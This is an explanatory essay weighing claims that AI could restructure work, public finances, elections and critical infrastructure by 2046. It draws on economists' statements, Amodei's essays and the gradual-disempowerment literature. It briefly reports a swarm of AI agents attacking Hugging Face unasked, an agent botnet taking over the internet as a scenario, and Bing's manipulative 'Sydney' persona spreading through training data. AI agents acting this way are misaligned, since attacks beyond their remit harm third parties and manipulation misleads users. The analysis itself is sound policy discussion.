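# Could AI disrupt the basic workings of society within ten to twenty years? The claims and the evidence

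## What the claim says and what would make it true

Many economists, AI researchers and company leaders think artificial intelligence (AI) could disrupt the basic workings of society within ten to twenty years. They mean how people earn a living, how governments raise money, how voters choose leaders, and how power grids and payment systems keep running. Other experts call this timeline guesswork, or expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did.

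The best-known recent form of the claim is "We Must Act Now", a four-sentence statement published on July 13, 2026. Its organizers were Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Tom Cunningham of METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do. More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, were initial signers, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's press release, *We Must Act Now* (2026). Within days, nearly 2,000 people had signed. Axios noted in *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* that the signers ranged politically from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the right.

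Some signers work for the companies that build the technology. The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare* lists Jeff Dean of Google, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Noam Brown and Sarah Friar of OpenAI. Korinek is on leave at Anthropic, where he leads the study of what the company calls transformative AI, according to *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy* (Buie-Moltz, 2026). These people know the systems well, but they also have an interest in the world believing that the systems are momentous.

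### What a signer agrees to

According to the statement, AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and "could" then transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, over "a vastly shorter time frame". It lists large-scale job displacement among the risks and major gains in living standards among the opportunities. Only the last sentence uses the word "must", in saying that economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to understand what is coming and build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI toward complementing people.

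"May" and "could" don't specify a probability, so someone who puts the chance at one in twenty can sign the same text as someone who thinks it nearly certain. The text gives a ten-year period for the power of AI but no date for its economic effects. The missing date was an obstacle for Andrew McAfee, Brynjolfsson's longtime co-author. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, he accepts the sentence about AI's power and would even use a stronger verb. But he asks whether "vastly shorter" means years instead of decades, and he does not believe there will be an unprecedented transformation by 2030.

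Signing the statement also does not mean endorsing any policy. The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can't see* points out that the text contains no number, bill or named institution. The Stanford economist Mordecai Kurz signed it, but told Guggenheim (2026), for the newsletter *AI & Tech Brief*, that it was too weak because it gave governments no principle to follow.

The text asks for early action, and several prominent non-signers objected to that. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution said policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing", and was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine. The economics writer Noah Smith argued on his blog, Noahpinion, that inventors cannot tell in advance whether a technology will help workers or replace them. James Watt, for example, could not have listed the uses of steam power in 1765. Smith also feared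 lending his name to whatever proposals the organizers might publish later. His views show that the same person can reject the claim for one part of society and accept it for another. He thinks doing nothing may be the right course on jobs, but he calls AI a very severe security threat that requires action.

Daron Acemoglu's signature is the one that needs explaining, because only a month earlier the MIT economist and Nobel laureate had told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, that he expected AI to add no more than 1 to 1.5% to GDP over a decade. By his own account, which Noahpinion quotes, he helped revise the first draft, which he could not have signed. He most wanted the ending about steering, since he regards the industry's present aims as a plan for pushing people out of meaningful work.

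AI could bring small economic gains and still cause large disruption, so a low estimate of its benefits is not, on its own, evidence that society will adjust easily. Suppose a firm pays a clerk $100 for a piece of work that software can do for $95. The economy gains $5, but the clerk loses $100, at least until they find other work. Automation that is only slightly cheaper than workers can therefore displace many people while barely raising GDP. Acemoglu told Guggenheim that if AI could do even a tenth of jobs within ten years, the disruption would be "huge".

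### Extinction and present-day harm are separate claims

A much-publicized statement in May 2023 said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Its signers included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The 2026 statement, "We Must Act Now", does not mention extinction. Bengio signed it too. Hassabis did not, though the day after its release he published an essay putting AI's impact at perhaps ten times that of the Industrial Revolution.

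Neither claim implies the other, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the other. A state could lose the revenue it needs for pensions without anyone's survival being at risk, and not all scenarios in which AI kills everyone include years of unemployment and fiscal trouble.

AI already does harm, for instance through scams that use faked voices and faces. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI harms, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The catalogue draws on news coverage, and many harms never reach the news. Part of the rise also comes from journalists paying closer attention, as *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) explains. The AI Incident Database (2026) warns against using clusters of entries to measure how often harm occurs.

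Even a perfect count of the harms from AI would not show whether it could disrupt the basic workings of society. Thousands of people can lose money to fraud while banks, courts and elections go on working. A count would also miss the disruption that the economists fear, which has mostly not begun. Platformer's *The loudest warning about AI and jobs yet* cites the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, which in June 2026 found no connection between AI use and changes in employment.

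### Four functions and three degrees of disruption

"Society" is too large a thing to test. Four of its functions cover most of what people in this debate worry about:

- earning a living through work;
- funding the state, which in most rich countries depends heavily on taxes on wages;
- choosing and checking those who govern, on the basis of facts that most people share;
- keeping essential systems secure, among them electricity, water, hospitals, communications and payments.

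The basic workings of society depend on one another. People who lose their jobs stop paying tax on their wages and start drawing benefits, so job losses strain the government's budget. They can also lead to political unrest. Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that in the past, revolutions followed wherever 30 or 40% of new graduates could not find jobs. That is a sweeping reading of history, and he added that revolutions are inherently unpredictable.

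This reference uses its own scale of disruption, which none of the people quoted here proposed. *Strain* means that existing rules cope, with temporary emergency measures if needed. *Restructuring* means that existing rules no longer work and lasting new ones have to replace them. *Breakdown* means that the function stops for a large part of the population.

| Function | Strain | Restructuring | Breakdown |
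|---|---|---|---|
| Earning a living through work | Unemployment rises; benefits carry people to new jobs | Wages no longer support a large share of adults, and the law creates another lasting source of income | Many households have neither wages nor a substitute |
| Funding the state | Deficits grow; governments adjust tax rates | Governments have to move the main tax burden from wages to something else | The state cannot pay pensions, salaries or debts |
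| Choosing and checking those who govern | Fakes multiply; courts and election offices still settle disputes | New rules on evidence, identity or campaigning replace rules that have failed | No count or court ruling commands general acceptance |
| Keeping essential systems secure | Attacks increase; operators restore service quickly | Operators have to rebuild systems under new rules | Power, payments or hospital care stay down for long periods |

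Two episodes that had nothing to do with AI show how the scale works, and where it is awkward.

US unemployment went from 3.5% in February 2020 to nearly 15% in April, as the pandemic closed much of the economy. Ordinary unemployment insurance was not enough, so Congress added $600 a week to benefits, extended them to the self-employed and sent money to most households. State offices fell far behind with payments, and some families waited weeks for money they badly needed. The episode counts as strain, though severe enough to look like breakdown, because employers took most people back and the old rules returned more or less as they had been. Unemployment was under 4% by the end of 2021, and the emergency programs had expired by then. If unemployment had stayed near 15% for five years, Congress would have had to make some of those programs permanent, and the episode would count as restructuring.

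Unemployment peaked lower in the financial crisis of 2008, at 10% in October 2009, but the crisis did more damage to the rules. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, lenders stopped trusting one another, and companies struggled to borrow even for a few days. The Treasury guaranteed money market funds, and Congress authorized $700 billion to prop up the financial system. Cash machines and card payments kept working, so the payment system did not break down for the public, although some credit markets came close. In 2010 Congress passed the Dodd–Frank Act, which created a consumer finance regulator and a new procedure for winding up large failing financial firms. Because these replacements lasted, the crisis counts as restructuring for finance, but only as strain for work, where Congress extended unemployment benefits and later let the extensions lapse.

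Ranking the two episodes by unemployment alone would reverse their order. Whether a shock passes matters more than its size. This will be very important for AI, because jobs that machines have learned to do will not return to people when a recession ends.

On this scale, the claim comes true if AI pushes at least one of the four functions to restructuring or breakdown in a major economy. Strain is not enough, because ordinary recessions cause it. AI must also be a main cause of the change. Aging populations would put pressure on pension budgets even without AI, so a pension reform in 2038 would count only to the extent that AI had forced it. Restructuring need not be a disaster. The claim would also come true if a country replaced its wage taxes in an orderly way because AI had reduced wages.

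### The window and the three views

The window here runs from 2036 to 2046. The first date comes from the statement's ten years, and the second decade allows for *diffusion*, the spread of a technology into everyday use, including the changes organizations make to use it. Diffusion can take far longer than invention. In *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right* (2026), Acemoglu gives the example of Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a dictation program that reached 95% accuracy in 1997. Consumers got almost nothing from it over the next twenty years because of corporate takeovers, a poor fit with the market and incompatible software.

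Diffusion takes longest to finish, and matters most, with a *general-purpose technology*, which is one that is used across most of the economy and leads to many further inventions. Electricity is the standard example. McAfee also counts AI as one, so he thinks a transformation is somewhere between likely and certain, though he doubts it will happen as fast as claimed.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means AI that matches or beats skilled people at most mental work. Guggenheim, reporting on Hassabis's essay, defines it more strictly, as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across all tasks. Because definitions vary, one forecaster may expect AGI in 2030 and another in 2040 even if both expect the same technical progress. The claim about disruption does not strictly require AGI under either definition. Acemoglu thinks huge productivity gains would need something close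 to AGI, but much less capable software can displace people from simple office work.

There are three main views of what AI will do to society over the next ten to twenty years. On the rapid-disruption view, AI may change society within years, faster than institutions can adjust. Korinek writes that societies had decades to adjust to steam, electricity and computers, but may have only a few years to adjust to AI. On the gradual-erosion view, people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step, without any sudden event. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put forward the normal-technology view, on which AI is a powerful general-purpose technology whose effects will unfold over decades. A summary titled *AI as Normal Technology* explains that safety requirements and slow organizational change delay real use even after AI does well in tests.

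A further objection to all three is that any date is speculation. Nela Richardson, chief economist of the payroll company ADP, has said that much of the debate on AI and employment is "guesswork", as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *'We are driving in the fog'*. Even the present is hard to measure. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo compared five measures of how "exposed" a job is to AI and found that they disagree most about the jobs people most often call endangered, such as telemarketing and tax preparation. Measures of what AI could do give higher figures than measures of what workers use it for. When the Wall Street Journal asked 16 leading economists about AI's effect on jobs, eight expected no net change, five expected losses and three expected gains, according to Platformer.

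The objection is a good one against anyone who confidently names a year, and equally against anyone who is confident that the change will be slow. Acemoglu calls his own low figure for jobs "no more than a guesstimate" in Business Today's *'AI won't take your job anytime soon'*. People draw different conclusions from the uncertainty depending on which mistake they fear more. Korinek argues that waiting for certainty means acting too late. McAfee would have governments build the capacity to respond quickly, but not try to steer the change until they can see what they are responding to.

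## The argument that AI will change society faster than institutions can adjust

Korinek argues against waiting because AI could change the economy faster than institutions can adjust. Suppose AI takes over much of a country's office work within five years, but the country needs fifteen to rebuild its tax system. For the ten years in between, it would have to fund pensions from taxes on wages, even though many people would no longer be earning them.

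Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, calls people who think this way "the alarmed". The group includes Korinek and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Tawil, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reduces their case about jobs to three premises, on AI's abilities, its adoption and the shortage of new work. Korinek and Amodei also say that institutions are slow. Put together, the argument runs:

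1. AI's abilities keep rising quickly.
2. They come to cover most mental work, so people who lose one job have few others to move to.
3. Firms adopt AI within years of its becoming good enough.
4. Laws, schools and welfare systems take longer than that to change.
5. Therefore at least one basic function of society needs restructuring, or breaks down, before 2046.

All four premises are empirical, though some are easier to check than others. Researchers can follow AI's abilities and firms' use of it from month to month, and legislatures have long track records. The jobs that people could move to are harder to study, because many of them don't exist yet. Tawil notes that 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940.

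For work and public finances, the argument depends most on the premise of fast adoption. Further progress in AI is necessary only if today's systems can't already displace large numbers of people. A shortage of other jobs is necessary for trouble with wages and taxes, but not for trouble with power grids, which attackers can damage whether or not any firm has adopted AI. The conclusion doesn't require institutions to be slow, since even a prompt replacement of wage taxes would count as restructuring. But if institutions are slow, people suffer in the meantime, and the affected function may break down before new rules are in place.

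### Korinek: years instead of decades

Korinek does not think automation has generally been bad for workers. In an article from UVA Darden, his business school, he gives the example of the spreadsheet, which took over much routine work with numbers. Labor markets kept up because computers improved slowly enough for new kinds of jobs to appear, but he worries that they can adjust only so fast. He told the Richmond Fed that in 2015 he expected AI to become very powerful within a couple of decades, but that it took one.

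He has also modeled the economics with Don Suh. In their model, automation lowers wages by crowding workers into the tasks that remain, while investment in equipment raises wages by making that remaining work more productive. Wages can keep rising if automation is slow enough. But if AI learns to do every task the human brain can do, which is how the model defines AGI, workers have no tasks left to move into, and wages collapse even as output grows faster than before. Wages can also fall well before AGI if automation outpaces investment.

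Korinek presented the model in October 2024 in *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI*, a set of slides for the Joint Vienna Institute, which trains public officials. He proposed using part of the extra output to compensate workers. The slides also set out three scenarios, and he gave each a probability of more than 10%: a boost like that of the internet boom, AGI within 20 years, and AGI within three to five years.

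His stronger statements are conditional as well. Tawil quotes him as writing that if the quest for AGI succeeds, labor may become "optional for the economy". In a talk to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which UVA Darden reported, he said that if the leading AI companies' predictions are right, "it's crunch time now". People reason the same way when they buy fire insurance, which they have to do before a fire, even if they think one is unlikely.

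### Amodei's three essays

Amodei published three long essays between January and September 2026, and each puts the danger in a different place.

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone for days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He writes that powerful AI could be one to two years away or considerably further, and he doesn't intend the essay to "communicate certainty or even likelihood".

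Such a system would be hard on workers because it could do many kinds of work. Earlier machines improved over decades, affected particular sectors and left people with clear roles, such as loading raw materials. AI has improved within a few years and threatens junior staff in many fields at once, according to Tawil's summary of the essay. A bookkeeper who would once have retrained as a paralegal may find that software can already do a paralegal's work.

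Companies and rich people could carry out most of the remedies in the January essay. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, thought the remedies more newsworthy than some of the warnings. Amodei wants AI companies to steer customers toward doing more with the same staff, which "may buy us some time", and employers to reassign people instead of firing them. In the long run, he suggests, very rich companies might keep paying employees whose work no longer has economic value. He also calls for philanthropy and progressive taxes, perhaps aimed at AI companies' profits. Anthropic's co-founders have committed to giving away 80% of their wealth.

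In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared slow-moving legislators to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Amodei argues that Congress can take several years to act, and in that time AI can go "from an amusing toy to the full country of geniuses". He bases his timing on scaling laws, the finding that AI systems improve predictably as developers add computing power. If these hold for "only a year or two longer", he expects powerful AI, which puts its arrival between mid-2027 and mid-2028. In January, the same phrase had meant 2027 to early 2028. The forecast date has moved later by about as much time as has passed, so no one can check it yet.

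On jobs he is more guarded in June than his reputation suggests. He sees a "decent possibility" that AI will cause significant and lasting job loss whatever anyone does, because it can substitute for human thinking in general. He proposes:

- better government statistics on displacement;
- wage insurance, which makes up the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job;
- tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs;
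- long-term support such as a universal basic income, if demand for labor falls for good, with the money coming from taxes on relevant companies or on capital gains.

He grants that some of these policies will be inefficient but thinks AI-driven growth will probably cover the cost. He also wants a safety regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration. Outside testers would check the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that failed.

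The third essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), is about security. Amodei writes that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. He is also concerned about an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that act on their own, attacked the software platform Hugging Face without being asked to. He worries that within 6 to 12 months (between March and September 2027) a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

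Amodei proposes slowing the improvement of AI models in three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic committed to do on its own. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei argues that even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it making AI systems reliable. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added principles for legislation, including speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself. He still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable.

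The change between June and September is larger than it looks. The job measures in the first two essays are meant to slow layoffs or help people through them, without slowing AI's progress. In September he no longer expected such measures alone to keep pace, and he asked for slower progress. His botnet scenario doesn't depend on businesses adopting AI, so a world where firms adopt it slowly would be about as exposed as any other.

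### The forecast about entry-level jobs

Amodei made his best-known forecast before any of the three essays appeared. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI could, in Axios's words, "wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and push unemployment to 10 to 20% within one to five years, or by May 2030 at the latest. In the January essay, as Tawil quotes it, he wrote that AI could "displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs", again within one to five years. Counted from that essay, the five years end in January 2031.

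The prediction about entry-level jobs will be hard to check. "Could" gives no probability, and Amodei has not said which jobs count as entry-level or whether a post that a firm never advertises counts as displaced. The unemployment prediction is much easier to check because governments publish the rate every month. The predicted rate is also less extreme than it sounds, since US unemployment reached 10% after the 2008 crisis, which counts only as "strain" for work on the scale used here.

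So far Amodei's forecast has little support from his own staff. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant impact of AI on the US labor market (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). But just over a year of the forecast's five had passed by then, and Amodei had always expected a delay. Kahn explains that Amodei forecast the loss of only half the jobs, despite expecting AI as capable as all humans within two years, because he thinks AI will take time to spread.

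Amodei's record suggests that he may still underestimate how long adoption will take. In early 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of software code within months. That was roughly right for Anthropic, but Kahn reported in January 2026 that the figure was about 20 to 40% in most other businesses. Amodei had correctly judged what AI could do but overestimated how quickly other companies would use it.

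He has since sounded more hopeful. In May 2026, according to Fortune (2026), he brought up the Jevons paradox, in which people often use more of something once it becomes cheaper to produce. If legal advice cost a tenth as much, people might buy enough of it to keep lawyers busy. He also cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest part of a system limits the speed of the whole. If AI does 90% of a job, the person who does the rest becomes the bottleneck and so remains valuable. But he added that AI is moving faster than past technologies. New demand may come too late for the people who lose their jobs first.

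### Who gains from the warning

Company leaders stand to profit from such claims. A chief executive who says his product may soon replace half of all junior office workers is also telling investors how much customers might pay for it. Quartz read the January essay as a "positioning statement" that presented Anthropic as the only company voicing its worries publicly. Kahn called it as much a marketing message as a prophecy, though he didn't think Amodei was insincere. By September, more money was at stake. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that Anthropic had confidentially submitted draft papers for a possible stock market listing.

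Regulation might help the leading companies too, since a rich firm can afford safety audits more easily than a small rival can. China's *Global Times* made a similar charge against the September essay, accusing Amodei of trying to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

Amodei answers that the producers of AI have "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming" (Axios interview, quoted in NewsGhana's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Halve Entry-Level Office Jobs*). In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, the commentator Ojha believes him because Amodei concedes where he could be wrong. A better defense is that some of Amodei's proposals, such as taxes on AI companies, would cost Anthropic money.

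The accusation also can't establish which claim is true if the motive fits opposite claims equally well. When Amodei predicted mass unemployment, critics could call it hype. When he turned to the Jevons paradox, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he was "pretty sure" AI had created more jobs than it destroyed, as The Decoder reports, the same critics could call it reassurance for investors and a nervous public.

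Many people who take the argument seriously have no commercial stake in AI. Paul Krugman, Joseph Stiglitz and Ben Bernanke signed "We Must Act Now", and so did Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who finds it "highly plausible" that AI will drastically transform economies, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Economists warn of AI's impacts on economy, jobs*. Korinek now has a stake, but according to CNA's *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI's economic impact*, he joined Anthropic in March 2026, well over a year after the Vienna slides. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) describes two broad possibilities. In one, cheaper and more capable machines strip human expertise of its economic value. In the other, people move from old work to new, and the hard part is managing the change.

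These signatures are good evidence that the AI industry did not invent the worry, but much weaker evidence for the premises, because the statement contains no prediction that firms will adopt AI quickly. Daron Acemoglu, who signed in the hope of changing AI's direction, expects AI to raise total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labor and capital) by only about 0.55% over a decade, according to Lichtenberg.

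Self-interest is a more serious problem for claims that outsiders cannot check. Anyone can look up the unemployment rate, but mainly employees of Anthropic and OpenAI know how much AI is speeding up AI research at their companies. The September essay relies heavily on claims about this speedup. Amodei's plan to let in outside evaluators would help, because they could report whether the speedup is real.

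### Why adoption matters more than the date of AGI

A hypothetical economy shows how much depends on how fast firms adopt AI. It has 100 million workers, 40 million of them in office work. Careers last forty years, so about a million office workers retire every year. In the late-AGI case, AI can do a quarter of the office work by 2030 and gets no further before 2046. In the early-AGI case, it can do all of the office work by 2030. In each case, firms then hand the work over to AI at an even pace, over either five years or forty.

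| What AI can do from 2030 | Time firms take | Office jobs cut per year | Layoffs per year, if firms first leave retirees' posts empty | Office jobs gone by 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of office work (late AGI) | 5 years | 2 million | 1 million | 10 million |
| A quarter of office work (late AGI) | 40 years | 250,000 | None | 4 million |
| All office work (early AGI) | 5 years | 8 million | 7 million | 40 million |
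| All office work (early AGI) | 40 years | 1 million | None | 16 million |

With late AGI and fast adoption, firms lay off 5 million people in five years, and 5 million young people who would have replaced retirees never get an office job. If none of these 10 million found other work, a tenth of the workforce would be idle by 2035, within the range Amodei gave for unemployment. The argument therefore holds without AGI, but late AGI also weakens it, because people would still be better than machines at a good deal of mental work and some of the 10 million would move into it. In Korinek's model, whether enough of them could do so within five years depends on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment.

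The argument fails if adoption is slow, even if AGI comes early, because institutions would have time to adjust. In a country with 40 million office jobs, firms that took forty years to automate them all would cut a million jobs a year, exactly the number of office workers who retire each year. Firms would hire no beginners during that time, which would be hard on young people, and the country might well have to rethink its schools and taxes, but it would have a generation to do so.

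In the late-AGI case, firms can make all the cuts through retirement if they take more than ten years to hand a quarter of the work to AI. If they move faster, they have to lay people off. Programming has so far moved faster, with AI writing 20 to 40% of the code in most businesses, up from almost nothing three years earlier. Programming is probably unusual, because writing code is only part of the job and programmers tend to try new software before anyone else.

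## The argument that people will lose influence gradually

Slow automation would give a country time to reform its schools and tax system. On the gradual-erosion view, its people could still end up worse off, because they would have less and less say over companies, government and culture. Slow change might even be harder to resist, since no single year would bring a crisis that made people act.

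Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest statement of this view in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to believe them and pass them on. People also control institutions deliberately, for instance by voting or boycotting, but institutions' dependence on people may matter more. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

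If AI can do people's work, the need for people shrinks, even if they keep every legal right they have now. For this to happen, managers, officials and consumers only have to keep choosing AI because it is cheaper or better. It doesn't require an AI system to plot against anyone or a small group to seize power.

### Economy, state and culture

In the US, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labor. People therefore decide most of what the economy produces, and most of them can do so only because they earn wages. If AI did the work, most income would no longer go to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want. Strikes would also achieve little against employers with hardly any human staff.

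Business owners may feel they have no choice but to leave decisions to AI, because a company whose managers check every decision would be slower than rivals that rely on AI and might not survive. Young people would also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, so going back to human staff would get harder every year.

Governments could step in, but they too might come to need people less. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers became more responsive because they needed their subjects' taxes and military service. Even a dictator needs guards, who can refuse orders. If AI collected the taxes, watched the streets and did much of the fighting, a government would risk less by ignoring its citizens. The companies that owned the AI would also have more money for lobbying, while workers would have less to give to unions and parties.

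The claim about culture is less familiar. Ideas and customs have always needed people to carry them, so an ideology that ruined its believers tended to disappear along with them. AI can now write, spread and respond to ideas, so harmful ones might survive without healthy human communities. Kulveit and colleagues give an example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved like a moody, manipulative character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and those texts ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, but it shows how a pattern can spread partly because AI models reproduce it easily.

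Culture matters to the other two because people have to agree that something is wrong before they can vote or protest about it. Agreement is harder to reach if most of their news and advice comes from AI systems that a company or a government controls.

Critics can reply that the economy, the state and culture keep one another in check, but their influence on one another can also do harm. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to influence both the law and public attitudes. A remedy in one area can also create a weakness in another. A government that polices AI-made propaganda gains power over what its citizens read.

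Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than ever, but their share of influence shrinks. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to secure basic needs or freedoms, even though the economy as a whole is rich.

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People live well on investments or state payments, while AI makes most economic decisions | AI businesses outbid people for land and energy, and necessities become unaffordable |
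| State | Elections continue and services improve, but politicians rely on AI to write and explain the laws | Officials and AI systems treat people as a nuisance to manage, under laws people cannot understand |
| Culture | Human art thrives in niches, while AI makes or selects most of what people read and watch | AI content reliably overrides people's judgment, or culture goes on mainly between AI systems |

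They give the Indigenous peoples of North America as an example of relative disempowerment. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists produce more elaborate work and reach more people, but their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live.

Many people might accept relative disempowerment if it came with good health and a high income. The further step to absolute disempowerment is the least certain part of the argument, because people who are rich and still vote would have to lose their comforts as well as their influence. Kulveit and colleagues answer that those comforts would by then depend on the goodwill of institutions that no longer needed people. They think the process could end in human extinction, but losing influence would be serious even if it didn't.

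### A state that lives on AI firms

Suppose a government raises $600 billion a year, of which $480 billion comes from taxes on wages and on what wage earners buy. If all wage earners went on strike for a month, the treasury would lose about $40 billion, or 80% of that month's revenue, so ministers would have to negotiate.

Twenty years later, AI does most of the work. The government raises $900 billion, but only $90 billion depends on people's work, and a handful of AI firms pay the rest. The same strike now costs the government $7.5 billion, or 10% of a month's revenue. If the AI firms moved abroad, the government would lose $810 billion a year, so ministers have good reason to listen to the firms first.

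AI could also weaken the financial case for government spending on people. Say a training program costs $10 billion and raises workers' pay by $50 billion over their careers. With taxes at 30%, the treasury gets $15 billion back. Once employers want little human work, the same program might raise pay by only $5 billion. The treasury would then get back $1.5 billion, so the program would no longer pay for itself, though it might still be worthwhile.

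The citizens of this country might well be better off than before, since their government has 50 percent more to spend. They can still vote out a government that treats them badly. But if the government ignored an election result, citizens would have little left to withhold from it.

Kulveit and colleagues compare such countries to "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue. Governments there can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and they answer less to everyone else. Norway is an exception because it grew rich on oil and stayed a democracy, but it was a democracy long before it found oil and still needs its people to work. A democracy that came to live on income from AI would also start with strong institutions, but it would need its people's work less.

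This is a problem for one of the remedies in Amodei's June essay, long-term income support that taxes on AI companies might fund. People without wages would need the money, but they would then depend on the government, which would depend on the AI firms. Giving citizens shares in those firms might be safer, because a government can stop a monthly payment more easily than it can confiscate property. Even ownership may not protect their influence, though. England's landed aristocracy owned a great deal at the start of the Industrial Revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs, an example that Kulveit and colleagues take from the AI researcher Beren Millidge.

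### Harms that accumulate

Institutions in this example run smoothly while serving people less. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) instead describes AI doing many kinds of harm, none of which would destroy society on its own. In this account, society gets worse at recovering from each harm until a further shock causes a collapse.

For example, a power company that needs three weeks to repair the damage from a cyberattack can finish before the next one if attacks come every four weeks. If staff shortages or budget cuts stretch repairs to five weeks, damage accumulates even though the attacks are no worse than before.

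Kasirzadeh sets her own scenario in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have appeared. Universal basic income has fallen short because companies resisted the taxes to fund it. Fakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and criminals have hijacked household devices to attack power grids. Then a cyberattack blacks out parts of three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another.

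The scenario is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh gives no probability for it. A chain this long is less likely than any single link in it. But her more general point, that the same attack does more harm to a society that is already weak, doesn't depend on this particular chain. She answers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that today's world is far more connected. COVID-19, for example, spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. Connections also help with recovery, though. Drug companies were delivering vaccines across borders within about a year of the outbreak.

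She counts a collapse as a catastrophe only if humanity never recovers from it. Much less would disrupt society's basic workings. The blackout would be enough if it lasted for months in one large country.

### Whether people would fight back

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that both accounts assume technical progress will continue unhindered while people look on. He says they include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it. English textile workers resisted mechanization by smashing machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike over AI, campaigners held hunger strikes, and activists tried to poison AI training data. Jedlička adds that the people AI displaces are often skilled professionals, who may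 be better placed to organize than earlier workers were.

Jedlička also doubts that all countries would follow the same path. The European Union has stronger traditions of protecting workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies use AI.

His term *social singularity* means a sudden break in how society behaves, caused by people expecting extremely powerful AI before it exists. If warnings convince enough people that such AI is coming, they may pass laws or start conflicts that change how it develops or prevent it.

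Some of this criticism does not apply to Kasirzadeh or to Kulveit and colleagues. The explicit assumption of "no external disruptions" comes from a different model, by Ishizaki and Sugiyama, which Jedlička discusses alongside theirs. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss several forms of resistance, such as taxes on AI revenue and laws that require human oversight. Neither account requires AI progress to be unhindered. A five-year pause in AI development would delay the loss of influence by roughly five years, unless people used the time to make keeping humans in charge cheaper or compulsory.

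The argument depends on resistance eventually failing, and Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to cause this. Keeping people in charge costs money, and the more it costs, the more a company or country gains by avoiding it. If Europe protected human roles and grew more slowly as a result, the strongest economies might be those where people had the least say. So differences between countries help preserve human influence only if the more cautious countries can keep up economically.

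People also have the most power to resist early on, when they have lost the least and have the least reason to resist. Hollywood writers could put pressure on the studios in 2023 because the studios needed scripts. If AI could write good scripts, a strike would put very little pressure on the studios.

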